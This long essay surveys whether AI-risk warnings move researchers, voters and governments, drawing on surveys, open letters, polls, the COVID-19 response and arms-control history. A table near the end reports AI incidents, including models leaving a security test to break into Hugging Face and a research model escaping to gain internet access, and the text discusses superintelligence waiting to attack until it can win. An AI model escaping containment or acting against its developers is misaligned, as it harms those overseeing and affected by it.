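Yudkowsky predicted that no advance in AI would be widely accepted as a sign that AGI was near. People would dispute what each advance meant, and distinguished researchers would keep calling AGI distant because their own work still felt hard. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Yudkowsky also did not expect stronger evidence to make people act sensibly. He wrote that a country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords in plain text would not become careful after a hundred million of them leaked.

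Grace (2021) doubted that people need an alarm, even for fires. She described a rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm also ringing, in which people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She argued that concern about a danger usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few brave people risk embarrassment by speaking early. She admitted that this process did not look obviously adequate for AI.

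Grace wrote in her 2022 essay that she could not remember having trouble discussing the danger with strangers. A make-up artist at Sephora gave her a long rant about advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed excitedly. She suspected that the sceptics who could not be persuaded were mostly intellectuals close to the AI safety community, especially on Twitter. Friendly conversations like these are weak evidence, since few people argue with a customer about such a subject. Grace was not very confident herself, and conceded that most people did not seem to consider AI the world's most pressing problem.

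### What AI researchers believed

Her better evidence came from surveys of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), and the 2023 survey had 2,778. The table gives the number of respondents and the median answer for each question, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

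| Respondents gave the chance of | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to do every task better than people | 559 people, 5% | 2,704 people, 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 people, 5% | 1,321 people, 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 162 people, 10% | 661 people, 10% |
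| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | Not asked | 655 people, 5% |

In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the question. These answers are hard to reconcile with the view Grace had often heard, that convincing AI professors was practically impossible.

The numbers are not very reliable, though. Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. The median estimate for extinction caused by losing control of AI was also higher than the median for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the second includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, but the wording evidently affects the answers a lot.

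The medians also stayed the same through the year ChatGPT came out, while the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers came to think AGI was much closer but no more dangerous than before, roughly as Yudkowsky would have expected.

Survey respondents agreed less about what to do. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and 54% called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think alignment was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. When Grace and colleagues asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

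Fear of losing a race cannot explain that last result, because the question told people to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. A more likely explanation is that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more probable than bad ones. The median researcher's estimate of a 5% risk is also too low to stop either player from building in Grace's two-player game, so a president who fully accepted that estimate might still race.

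More explanation might raise the estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that the least concerned tended to be the least familiar with them. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. But people who dismiss a danger also have little reason to read about it, and those who seek out the subject are often worried already. For example, the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50% before it began, ten times that of the researchers in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

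### Three public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little.

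No leading laboratory paused in response. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from MIRI, notes that Musk has said he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". More than 350 experts and public figures signed at first, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the danger seriously, which Yudkowsky had thought only a fire alarm could create.

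The May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI largely worked. Politicians who worried about extinction could now point to people building the technology who had signed it. In *The Problem*, a summary of its case, MIRI cites the statement as widely endorsed by senior researchers, but complains that the pace of AI had caught governments and voters "flat-footed".

But the sentence contains no proposal for a training limit, law or treaty, so an executive could sign it and go on building. In 2022, Grace had guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders that the danger was "a massive deal" would bring a decent slowdown. Three of the most important ones signed, and their companies kept training more powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, but only for weeks. Either the leaders agreed with the sentence without being convinced that the danger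 was a massive deal, or convincing them matters less than Grace thought when each company expects the others to carry on.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked for much more, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen. The three company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign this statement, which called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build.

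### What voters would pay for

Polls of American adults show a similar drop between agreeing and acting.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Would you support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development? | 69% in support |
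| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Which of several dangers is most likely to cause human extinction? | 42% nuclear war, 4% AI |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% only once proven safe and controllable, or never |

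Before asking about a pause, YouGov told people that more than a thousand technology leaders had called for one, which probably raised support. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked a more balanced question and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one, so Byrnes's claim that everybody likes technological development looks wrong as a description of American opinion about AI.

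He was more accurate about the public's priorities. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, about 1% or fewer mentioned technology of any kind. Politicians can safely ignore what a large majority thinks about an issue if those people will vote based on something else.

The polls are least informative about what people would give up to restrain AI. Gallup mentioned slower development, but respondents did not have to say whether they would accept a smaller pension or a later cancer drug in exchange for a halt. In the same Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both caution and an American lead, and have not had to decide which they want more.

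Strong concern does not guarantee action. Far more people worry about climate change than about extinction from AI, yet countries keep burning fossil fuels because their economies depend on them. European opposition kept out most genetically modified crops, partly because few farmers there depended on them. In early 2023, AI looked more like these crops than like fossil fuels, but companies and households rely on it more each year. Persuading people to give it up therefore probably gets harder, even as the danger gets easier to explain.

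### Whether fear made governments hurry

Yudkowsky also imagined, in September 2021, that if the public did become afraid, opportunistic officials would use that fear to argue "that's why We must have Our AGI first so it will be Good". He worried that a frightened public would trust only a government project, which he expected to be much harder to improve than DeepMind.

Another participant in that discussion pointed out that public opposition had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the opposition had blocked good uses along with bad ones and driven the science into other countries, so it was a poor example of steering public fear towards a sensible end.

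Grace thought that people can slow something down without directing it precisely. Ignorant regulators hold up whole industries every day, usually by accident, and people who merely dislike genetic engineering can impede it without understanding it. This answers the worry about a clumsy public reaction well, but not the worry about a government that builds AGI itself, because such a government could exempt its own project from the rules.

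Some American officials have since argued much as Yudkowsky predicted. In a June 2024 interview Trump called AI alarming and said that the United States had to take the lead over China. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

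More often, though, officials who want speed play the danger down. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The Trump administration's AI plan that July, titled *Winning the Race*, mainly promised economic and military strength. The Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project in November 2025, was a programme for using AI in scientific research, not for building AGI. These officials were hurrying because they wanted the benefits, and would probably have done so even if nobody had warned the public.

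Other officials cited the danger as a reason for caution. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, quoted the extinction sentence in a speech in October 2023 and announced an institute to test new models, but said Britain would not rush to regulate. That month President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, and that December Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres. Some legislatures have since passed laws on frontier AI. In China, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks, and in the same session urged the country to become self-reliant in chips and software.

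On this record, frightened governments have not reliably raced, but they have not given up much either. If persuasion backfires, it will most likely be because officials come to believe that AGI is close and powerful without also believing that nobody knows how to control it, which would give them a strong reason to hurry.

The clearest case of backfiring involves companies. Grace noted that many people who cared about AI safety had gone on to build AI, and some of them ran the laboratories. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

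## What the COVID-19 response was taken to show about governments

Even a government that accepts a danger can respond to it badly. The pessimists expected this well before 2020, and they later cited the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Experts had warned of a pandemic for years, and almost everybody wanted to stop it. The pessimists argued that if governments could not handle COVID-19, they would not handle AGI.

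### Civilizational inadequacy

The theory behind this expectation comes from Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which starts with the stock market. Hardly anyone can predict that Microsoft shares will rise 5% in the next two months, because thousands of well-paid people are looking for pricing errors. Anyone who finds one makes money by trading on it, which also corrects the price. Yudkowsky expects even large, obvious mistakes to last where nobody can profit from fixing them.

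Yudkowsky's opening example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. Investors who agreed could not gain by betting against Japanese shares, because prices already reflected the bad policy. Only the bank's governors could change it, and they earned no bonus when the economy grew. In 2013 a new governor began printing money on a huge scale. He writes that the economy had been shrinking and immediately grew by 2.3%.

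Matthew Barnett checked the figures and reported in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession, and that its trend did not visibly change afterwards. He thought the example failed to show that Yudkowsky had known better than the Bank of Japan's economists, though he did not think the bank was wrong to print money.

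In a later chapter, Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. The people who decide may not be the people who benefit, as at the Bank of Japan. People with the right information may have no way to prove it to others. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that they would all gain by leaving together but that nobody would gain by leaving alone. Miller saw the race to AGI this way.

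The theory explains how a bad policy can survive, but it cannot show that a particular policy is bad or how often governments fail. The pessimists needed cases to show those things, and COVID-19 was the biggest in decades.

### The pandemic as a rehearsal

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that governments mostly wasted their chances during COVID-19 to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. People often find a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the world over several years before AGI arrives, reassuring because it leaves time to do these three things.

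Governments had experience of SARS, a related virus, from 2003, but its lessons did not apply well to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the disease spread in China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or prepare to test people. Many commentators still dismissed the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. They often looked prudent, while people who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. Krakovna expected the same with AI, and concluded that AGI arriving gradually might not be much safer than AGI arriving suddenly unless institutions improved.

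Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the comparison was too harsh. Most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That is too slow for an outbreak that doubles every three days and so grows about a thousandfold in a month, but it would be quick enough if AI gave several years of warning. Shah also expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI improved, so people could study them in weaker systems. He thought people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible, so he put the chance of extinction in a gradual takeoff below 80% and probably below 50%.

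Another participant answered that governments had failed at simple, familiar tasks as well as new ones. Shah accepted that this weakened his claim that governments had responded poorly because the problem was new, but not his point about time. A review added to Krakovna's essay after the Omicron variant appeared was also mixed. Britain had delayed a lockdown to avoid cancelling Christmas, and several countries had banned travel when the variant was already spreading at home. But governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus.

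### Too little restraint or too much

In their September 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what kind of failure the pandemic had been. Yudkowsky thought the best cooperation one could hope for was what the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war, including setting up a direct line between their leaders. He called this "lost social technology" and thought the two countries could no longer set up such a line if they didn't already have one. This was too pessimistic, since the American and Russian militaries opened a new line to prevent accidental clashes in March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine.

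His main forecast was that governments would not react to AGI at all until people died. He gave any single government a more than 50% chance of preparing no better than governments had for pandemics before 2020 or for mortgage defaults before 2007. Matching the pandemic preparations would take more than it sounds, because before 2020 states already had binding international health rules, national pandemic plans and some stockpiles. They still have no treaty in force for AGI.

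If governments did react, Yudkowsky expected them to do "exactly the wrong thing, in some unpredictable specific way". His example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests in the United States. In February 2020 the government's COVID-19 test kits were faulty, and the FDA barred hospital laboratories from using their own tests without emergency authorisation. It relaxed the rule at the end of the month, after the virus had been spreading for weeks.

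Ngo said one could instead conclude that governments will restrict new technology "even at colossal expense" to avoid a small risk of large harm. He offered this as a sign that Yudkowsky was picking the gloomiest interpretation, not as his main prediction. Yudkowsky found the suggestion absurdly optimistic. He said the hospital tests were well established and the rule did more harm than it prevented. He added that if governments were so cautious, they would also have agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

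The FDA's record gives Ngo some support. Another example in Yudkowsky's book concerned babies who cannot digest food and need nutrients through a drip. Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* explains that the standard American fluid used soybean oil, while Europe had one with fish oil. Marginal Revolution's *The FDA Is Still Much Too Strict* (2021) quotes a harsher version of the story, in which babies kept dying because adding fish oil was illegal until the FDA approved it. Elsewhere in the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that regulation had also held back vaccines and cheap housing, and he expected it to stop AI from adding much to the economy before AGI arrived.

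A government that blocks useful medicine by accident might still be able to block AGI on purpose. Yudkowsky's view is consistent only if regulators stop people from selling things but leave researchers alone, and the rules for drugs and viruses fit that pattern fairly well. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a drug, but for a long time most scientists could make a virus more dangerous in the laboratory without asking any regulator. AI companies train their models in private and sell them afterwards, so rules that cover only sales would not cover training, the most dangerous step. If that explanation is right, the pandemic is evidence about which laws exist as much as about how competent governments are.

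### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The disputed cases, according to Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025), are those that make a virus better at infecting people. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts how, in early 2012, American officials showed the virologist Michael Imperiale two draft papers on altering a deadly bird flu so that it might spread between humans. A foreign government thought one draft was too risky to post or email. The officials who had funded the work considered it vital for pandemic preparation, but some scientists feared it could start a pandemic.

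Nate Soares based his argument on this research. In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to work on making governments sensible about biological risk, as practice. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) reported that they had achieved "approximately nothing". A warning shot is a harmful but survivable incident that might move governments to act. A pandemic that killed millions was about as large as a warning shot can be, and the virus might have escaped from a laboratory. By his account, the only opposition to a ban came from a handful of researchers who thought the experiments were interesting and might help. AI has an enormous industry behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He argued that if governments could not ban the virus experiments, they would not restrain AI.

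He considered two replies. The first was that AI might need only small, simple interventions, a position he said he did not understand well enough to argue fairly. The second was that the advisers who understood biological risk were young and unknown, but would be senior by the next crisis. He had some sympathy for this, but he doubted that good advisers make much difference and asked why anyone expected them to be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

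The history of American rules is less one-sided than "approximately nothing" suggests:

- **2012:** Flu researchers voluntarily pause work on making bird flu more transmissible. The pause lasts about a year.
- **October 2014:** The US government stops new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Earlier that year federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox.
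- **December 2017:** The government lifts the pause and has a committee review risky proposals instead.
- **May 2024:** The Biden administration announces broader rules, to start a year later.
- **May 2025:** President Trump orders a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials write a new policy, and ends such funding in China and Iran. The officials have 120 days and miss the deadline.

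Soares was right in October 2022 that the pandemic had changed very little. By 2025 it had helped to change American policy on gain-of-function research, though partly for partisan reasons. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how scientists had kept the debate among themselves until COVID-19 made it public. The order that changed the policy came more than five years after the pandemic began and covers only research funded by the American government.

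In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on their book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the work, but they see little or no global coordination. They think a ban would have had almost no downside, so even a remote chance of a laboratory leak should have justified it.

The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement asks states to manage laboratory risks better, but it does not ban gain-of-function research, and it gives the organisation no power to order lockdowns or change national laws. States began negotiating it in December 2021 and adopted the text in May 2025, without the United States, which had left the talks that January. The agreement cannot take effect until states adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them, and sixty states then ratify the agreement. States finished amending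 the older International Health Regulations sooner, in June 2024. Those amendments came into force in September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected them, but they concern detecting and responding to outbreaks.

After millions of deaths, states agreed on new international rules to prepare for the next pandemic, but not to limit research that might cause one. This weakens the hope that an AI disaster would lead to a halt, because investing in defences would again be the easier response. But the pandemic is a weaker test than Soares suggests, for two reasons. Nobody has established where the virus came from, so governments that believed in a natural origin had much less reason to blame laboratories. One reader of his post also remarked that few of the people working on biological risk had made a ban on such research their priority, so the pandemic barely tested whether a push for one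 would succeed.

### Competent governments and late reactions

Another reader objected that Soares was judging governments by a single failure, and pointed out that they had acted on the Year 2000 computer bug, tracked dangerous asteroids and helped secure Soviet nuclear material after the Cold War. This reader thought a government's response depends on particulars, such as whether the danger threatens politicians personally, how suddenly it strikes and whether officials already have a plan.

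Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that nobody denied governments sometimes succeed. MIRI, he said, considered restraining AGI harder than anything governments had done before, including their best work on nuclear weapons. A plan that relies on them therefore needs evidence that outsiders can make at least one government perform better than any ever has. In his view, the pandemic was a chance to produce such evidence, but governments had not even met their usual standard. He still thought marginal improvements could help.

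This argument is more careful than "governments failed at COVID-19, so they will fail at AGI", but it depends mostly on the claim that the bar is so high, not on the pandemic. The FDA's rules on tests are little evidence for that claim.

Governments also differed enormously. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on the last day of 2019 and recorded seven COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020, when the United States had recorded about 350,000. One researcher with first-hand experience of how governments worked in the pandemic argued that a sensible early response was therefore possible, and gave Australia, Vietnam, New Zealand, Czechia and Iceland as further examples. He thought it helped for politicians to have somebody who understood the problem well when they began to panic. Most governments then copied what others were doing.

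Others answered that Taiwan had learned from SARS, while no country will have experience with an earlier AGI. COVID-19 was also an easier problem than AGI, since people understand infection, masks are cheap and a virus does not plan against those who fight it. But governments could take AGI more seriously because it might threaten the survival of states, which the pandemic never did.

Variation in how well governments respond matters less for AI than it did for COVID-19. Taiwan's good response protected Taiwan, but good AI policy in New Zealand would protect nobody if an American company built an unaligned superintelligence. The relevant governments are those of the countries with the leading developers and the most chips, above all the United States and China. In early 2020, the United States was slow to test for the virus, and local officials in China reprimanded doctors who raised the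 alarm.

Vaccines were the great success of the COVID-19 response. Moderna settled on its design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December 2020. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop. Governments helped by paying for doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Yudkowsky would answer that getting permission took most of a year, even though the design took only days. Either way, governments helped speed up a technology that nearly everyone wanted, whereas restraining AGI development would require them to hold one back.

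Lockdowns are a better reply. By early April 2020 governments had told about half the world's people to stay at home, at vast cost, and few forecasters had expected it. When Ngo raised this, Yudkowsky admitted, "I didn't even realize that was an option!" In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert had named this kind of mistake sleepwalk bias, the tendency to imagine that people will walk into a disaster without changing course as it gets closer. Somebody who predicts what governments will do from how they treat a distant danger will miss whatever they do once they are frightened.

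Sleepwalk bias is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's forecast that governments will not react. It is weaker evidence that they would react in time, because halting AGI development after somebody has built an unaligned superintelligence saves no one, whereas even a late lockdown saves lives.

Paul Christiano took a position between the two sides in his June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list. He called it "wishful thinking" to answer a story of doom by saying that people would not let it happen, and he saw a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the risk. That still leaves some chance of success, which people can try to increase.

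### How much one pandemic can prove

Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether governments are capable of restraining AGI. If governments are incapable, the chance of a poor response to COVID-19 might be 95%. If they are capable, it might still be 60%, because capable governments often handle new emergencies badly. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are incapable, given a poor response, is (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 61%.

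The table applies the same rule to other starting points and readings of the evidence. All the numbers are invented. In the second row, banning gain-of-function research is assumed to be so easy that capable governments would have failed to do it only 30% of the time. The third row adds the vaccines to the evidence in the first, assuming that capable governments had a 50% chance of such a success and incapable ones 30%.

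| Evidence | Starting at 20% incapable | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor response to COVID-19 | 28% | 61% | 86% |
| No ban on gain-of-function research | 44% | 76% | 93% |
| Poor response, but fast vaccines | 19% | 49% | 79% |

Soares chose his example well, since the failure to ban gain-of-function research changes the estimate much more than the poor response in general. But people whose initial estimates are far apart still disagree widely in every row. Krakovna, who had written one of the most pessimistic essays on the subject, told a reader that the pandemic had changed her view only slightly. Bensinger also doubted that MIRI's conclusion needed more data.

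Moving someone from 50% to above 90% would take five independent failures, each as informative as the one in the first row. The pandemic response included many more than five failures, from masks to tests to travel bans, but they are not independent. The same officials made most of them in the same few months, so counting each separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### AI incidents as warning shots

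By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares allowed that a warning shot might help if people prepared for it, but they did not expect a clear one. They argued that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, and that a superintelligence would not attack until it could win. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could blame the person who misused it or offer a better AI as the solution. But they noted that after the September 2001 attacks, the American government overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. People who had a ban on superintelligence ready could use a lesser AI disaster in the same way.

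*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists conditions for an effective warning shot. The event must come early enough and be sudden, surprising and vivid. People must blame AI for it and want less AI afterwards, rather than more AI for defence. Somebody must also have a workable policy ready. According to the post, a pandemic made with AI probably would not qualify, since investigators might never learn that AI was involved and AI would help to develop the vaccine.

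Several incidents have since put the claim to a mild test.

| Incident | AI's part | Limits that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking campaign disclosed by Anthropic, November 2025 | An agent built on Claude carried out most of the operation | Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts |
| Breach of nine Mexican government agencies, 2025–26 | Hackers used AI coding agents to exploit weaknesses | None on AI development |
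| Sexualised images on X, January 2026 | Grok, xAI's chatbot, altered photographs of real women and children | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for some weeks, and X restricted image editing |
| Attack on Minnesota water utilities, July 2026 | Unconfirmed | None on AI development |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models left an internal security test | OpenAI paused some of its own training |
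| Escape of an OpenAI research model, September 2026 | The model gained limited internet access | OpenAI paused again and restarted the model's training |

Governments acted fastest on Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it within about two weeks of the first reports, and British and European regulators opened investigations that month. The harm was easy to see, everybody knew which product had caused it, and those governments gave up little by blocking it. But they restricted what the chatbot could do for its users and left xAI free to train its successor, much as the FDA controls what companies may sell.

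The two OpenAI incidents are closer to what the pessimists fear, because the models did something their developer had not intended. Nobody was injured, and the only limits on training were ones OpenAI chose for itself. No government has capped or halted the development of more capable AI because of any incident in the table.

Yudkowsky and Soares predicted this, but it is weak evidence for their view, since even a capable government might not halt an industry over a break-in that hurt no one. The incidents are also recent, and the American government took five years to change its policy on gain-of-function research in response to COVID-19.

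Small incidents have sometimes been enough to prompt government restrictions. Nobody died in the laboratory accidents of 2014, yet the US government stopped funding the riskiest virus research within months. It only had to withhold money, and officials had a policy to adopt because a group of scientists had publicly asked for limits that July. Supporters of an AI halt have drafted treaties in advance so that governments would likewise have a policy ready. However, private investors fund most AI development, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to ban it.

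## What past arms control and research bans show

States have banned or capped dangerous technologies before, and scientists have sometimes voluntarily stopped dangerous research. People who want an AI agreement cite these cases to show that restraint is possible. Pessimists cite the failures, or argue that the successes were easier than an AI agreement would be. Rob Bensinger claims that restraining AGI would be harder than anything governments have ever done, and judging that claim requires knowing what they have done. The table lists the cases cited most often.

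| Case | What it limited | Who agreed | How they checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All nuclear work with military uses | Ten of the twelve members of a UN commission | A UN agency would have run or inspected the plants | It never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five countries | About 190 states | Inspectors visit civilian nuclear plants | Nine countries have the bomb |
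| START, 1991 | Long-range nuclear weapons, to 6,000 warheads a side | The United States and the Soviet Union | Satellites and inspections on site | Both sides met the limits by 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making or keeping biological weapons | Almost 190 states | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | 193 states | Inspectors visit arsenals and chemical plants | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but a few cheated |
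| Asilomar, 1974–75 | Some experiments that join DNA from different organisms | Molecular biologists | Nobody checked | The pause held for about seven months, until rules replaced it |
| Human cloning and germline editing | Making cloned babies, or babies with edited genes that they can pass on | Dozens of countries, mostly through their own laws | National regulators | No confirmed clone, and three known edited babies |

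### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. A committee led by the US officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed that a UN agency own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

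President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who made the plan tougher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could veto the punishment. The Soviet Union would have to let others survey its nuclear resources at the start, while the United States would hand over its bombs at the end. The Soviet Union instead proposed destroying all bombs within three months and keeping the veto. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

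Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Stalin wanted his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they worried little about an arms race. Better diplomacy would probably not have helped. The plan could have succeeded only if history had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally armed.

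The order of the steps was itself a problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with, the size of its uranium reserves and the state of its research. The United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. An AI agreement that began with a full survey of China's data centres would invite the same complaint.

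The episode also shows that governments sometimes consider drastic measures. Less than a year after Hiroshima, official American policy was to put much of the new nuclear industry under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think such proposals are taken seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. They warn that governments may have to act on AI before it produces anything as vivid as Hiroshima. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. States settled for roughly that kind of enforcement when they created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

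### Treaties on weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the first five keep theirs. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, though the country has built bombs anyway. South Africa dismantled the six it had.

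The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a great success by most standards, but four countries got the bomb outside it in under sixty years. For AGI, the pessimists would consider even one country developing it outside an agreement to be a failure.

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, applied to countries that already had thousands of warheads. Each side could count the other's missiles by satellite and send inspectors to its bases. START expired in 2009. Its successor, New START, capped deployed warheads at 1,550 a side, but Russia suspended participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) had already described the collapse of the Cold War arms control regime.

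These endings support Yudkowsky's view that restraint only causes delay, but the delays were long. START and New START each lasted 15 years. The 1922 Washington naval limits lasted about 13, and the Cold War treaties on missile defences and on intermediate-range missiles lasted about 30 each. Yudkowsky was allowing for a delay of three months to two years. The comparison somewhat overstates how well treaties work, because it leaves out negotiations that never produced one.

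Pessimists have most reason to cite the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. A great power had cheated for almost two decades, with the treaty in force for most of that time, and faced almost no consequences.

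Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have made a difference. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. But Syria kept some of its sarin after joining in 2013 and used it in 2017. British investigators blamed Russian agents for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, a year after Russia said it had destroyed its whole stock. Armies also gave up less than it seems, because soldiers with masks and suits can survive chemical weapons fairly well. Grace included weapons in her list of technologies that people have held back from, but added that "maybe these just aren't useful".

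### Scientists who held back

In 2015 MIRI published two case studies by Grace, then on its staff, of people who were said to have prevented a technological danger. One was the physicist Leó Szilárd, who saw in the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the study, he patented the chain reaction secretly in 1934, but this did not keep the idea secret or interest the military.

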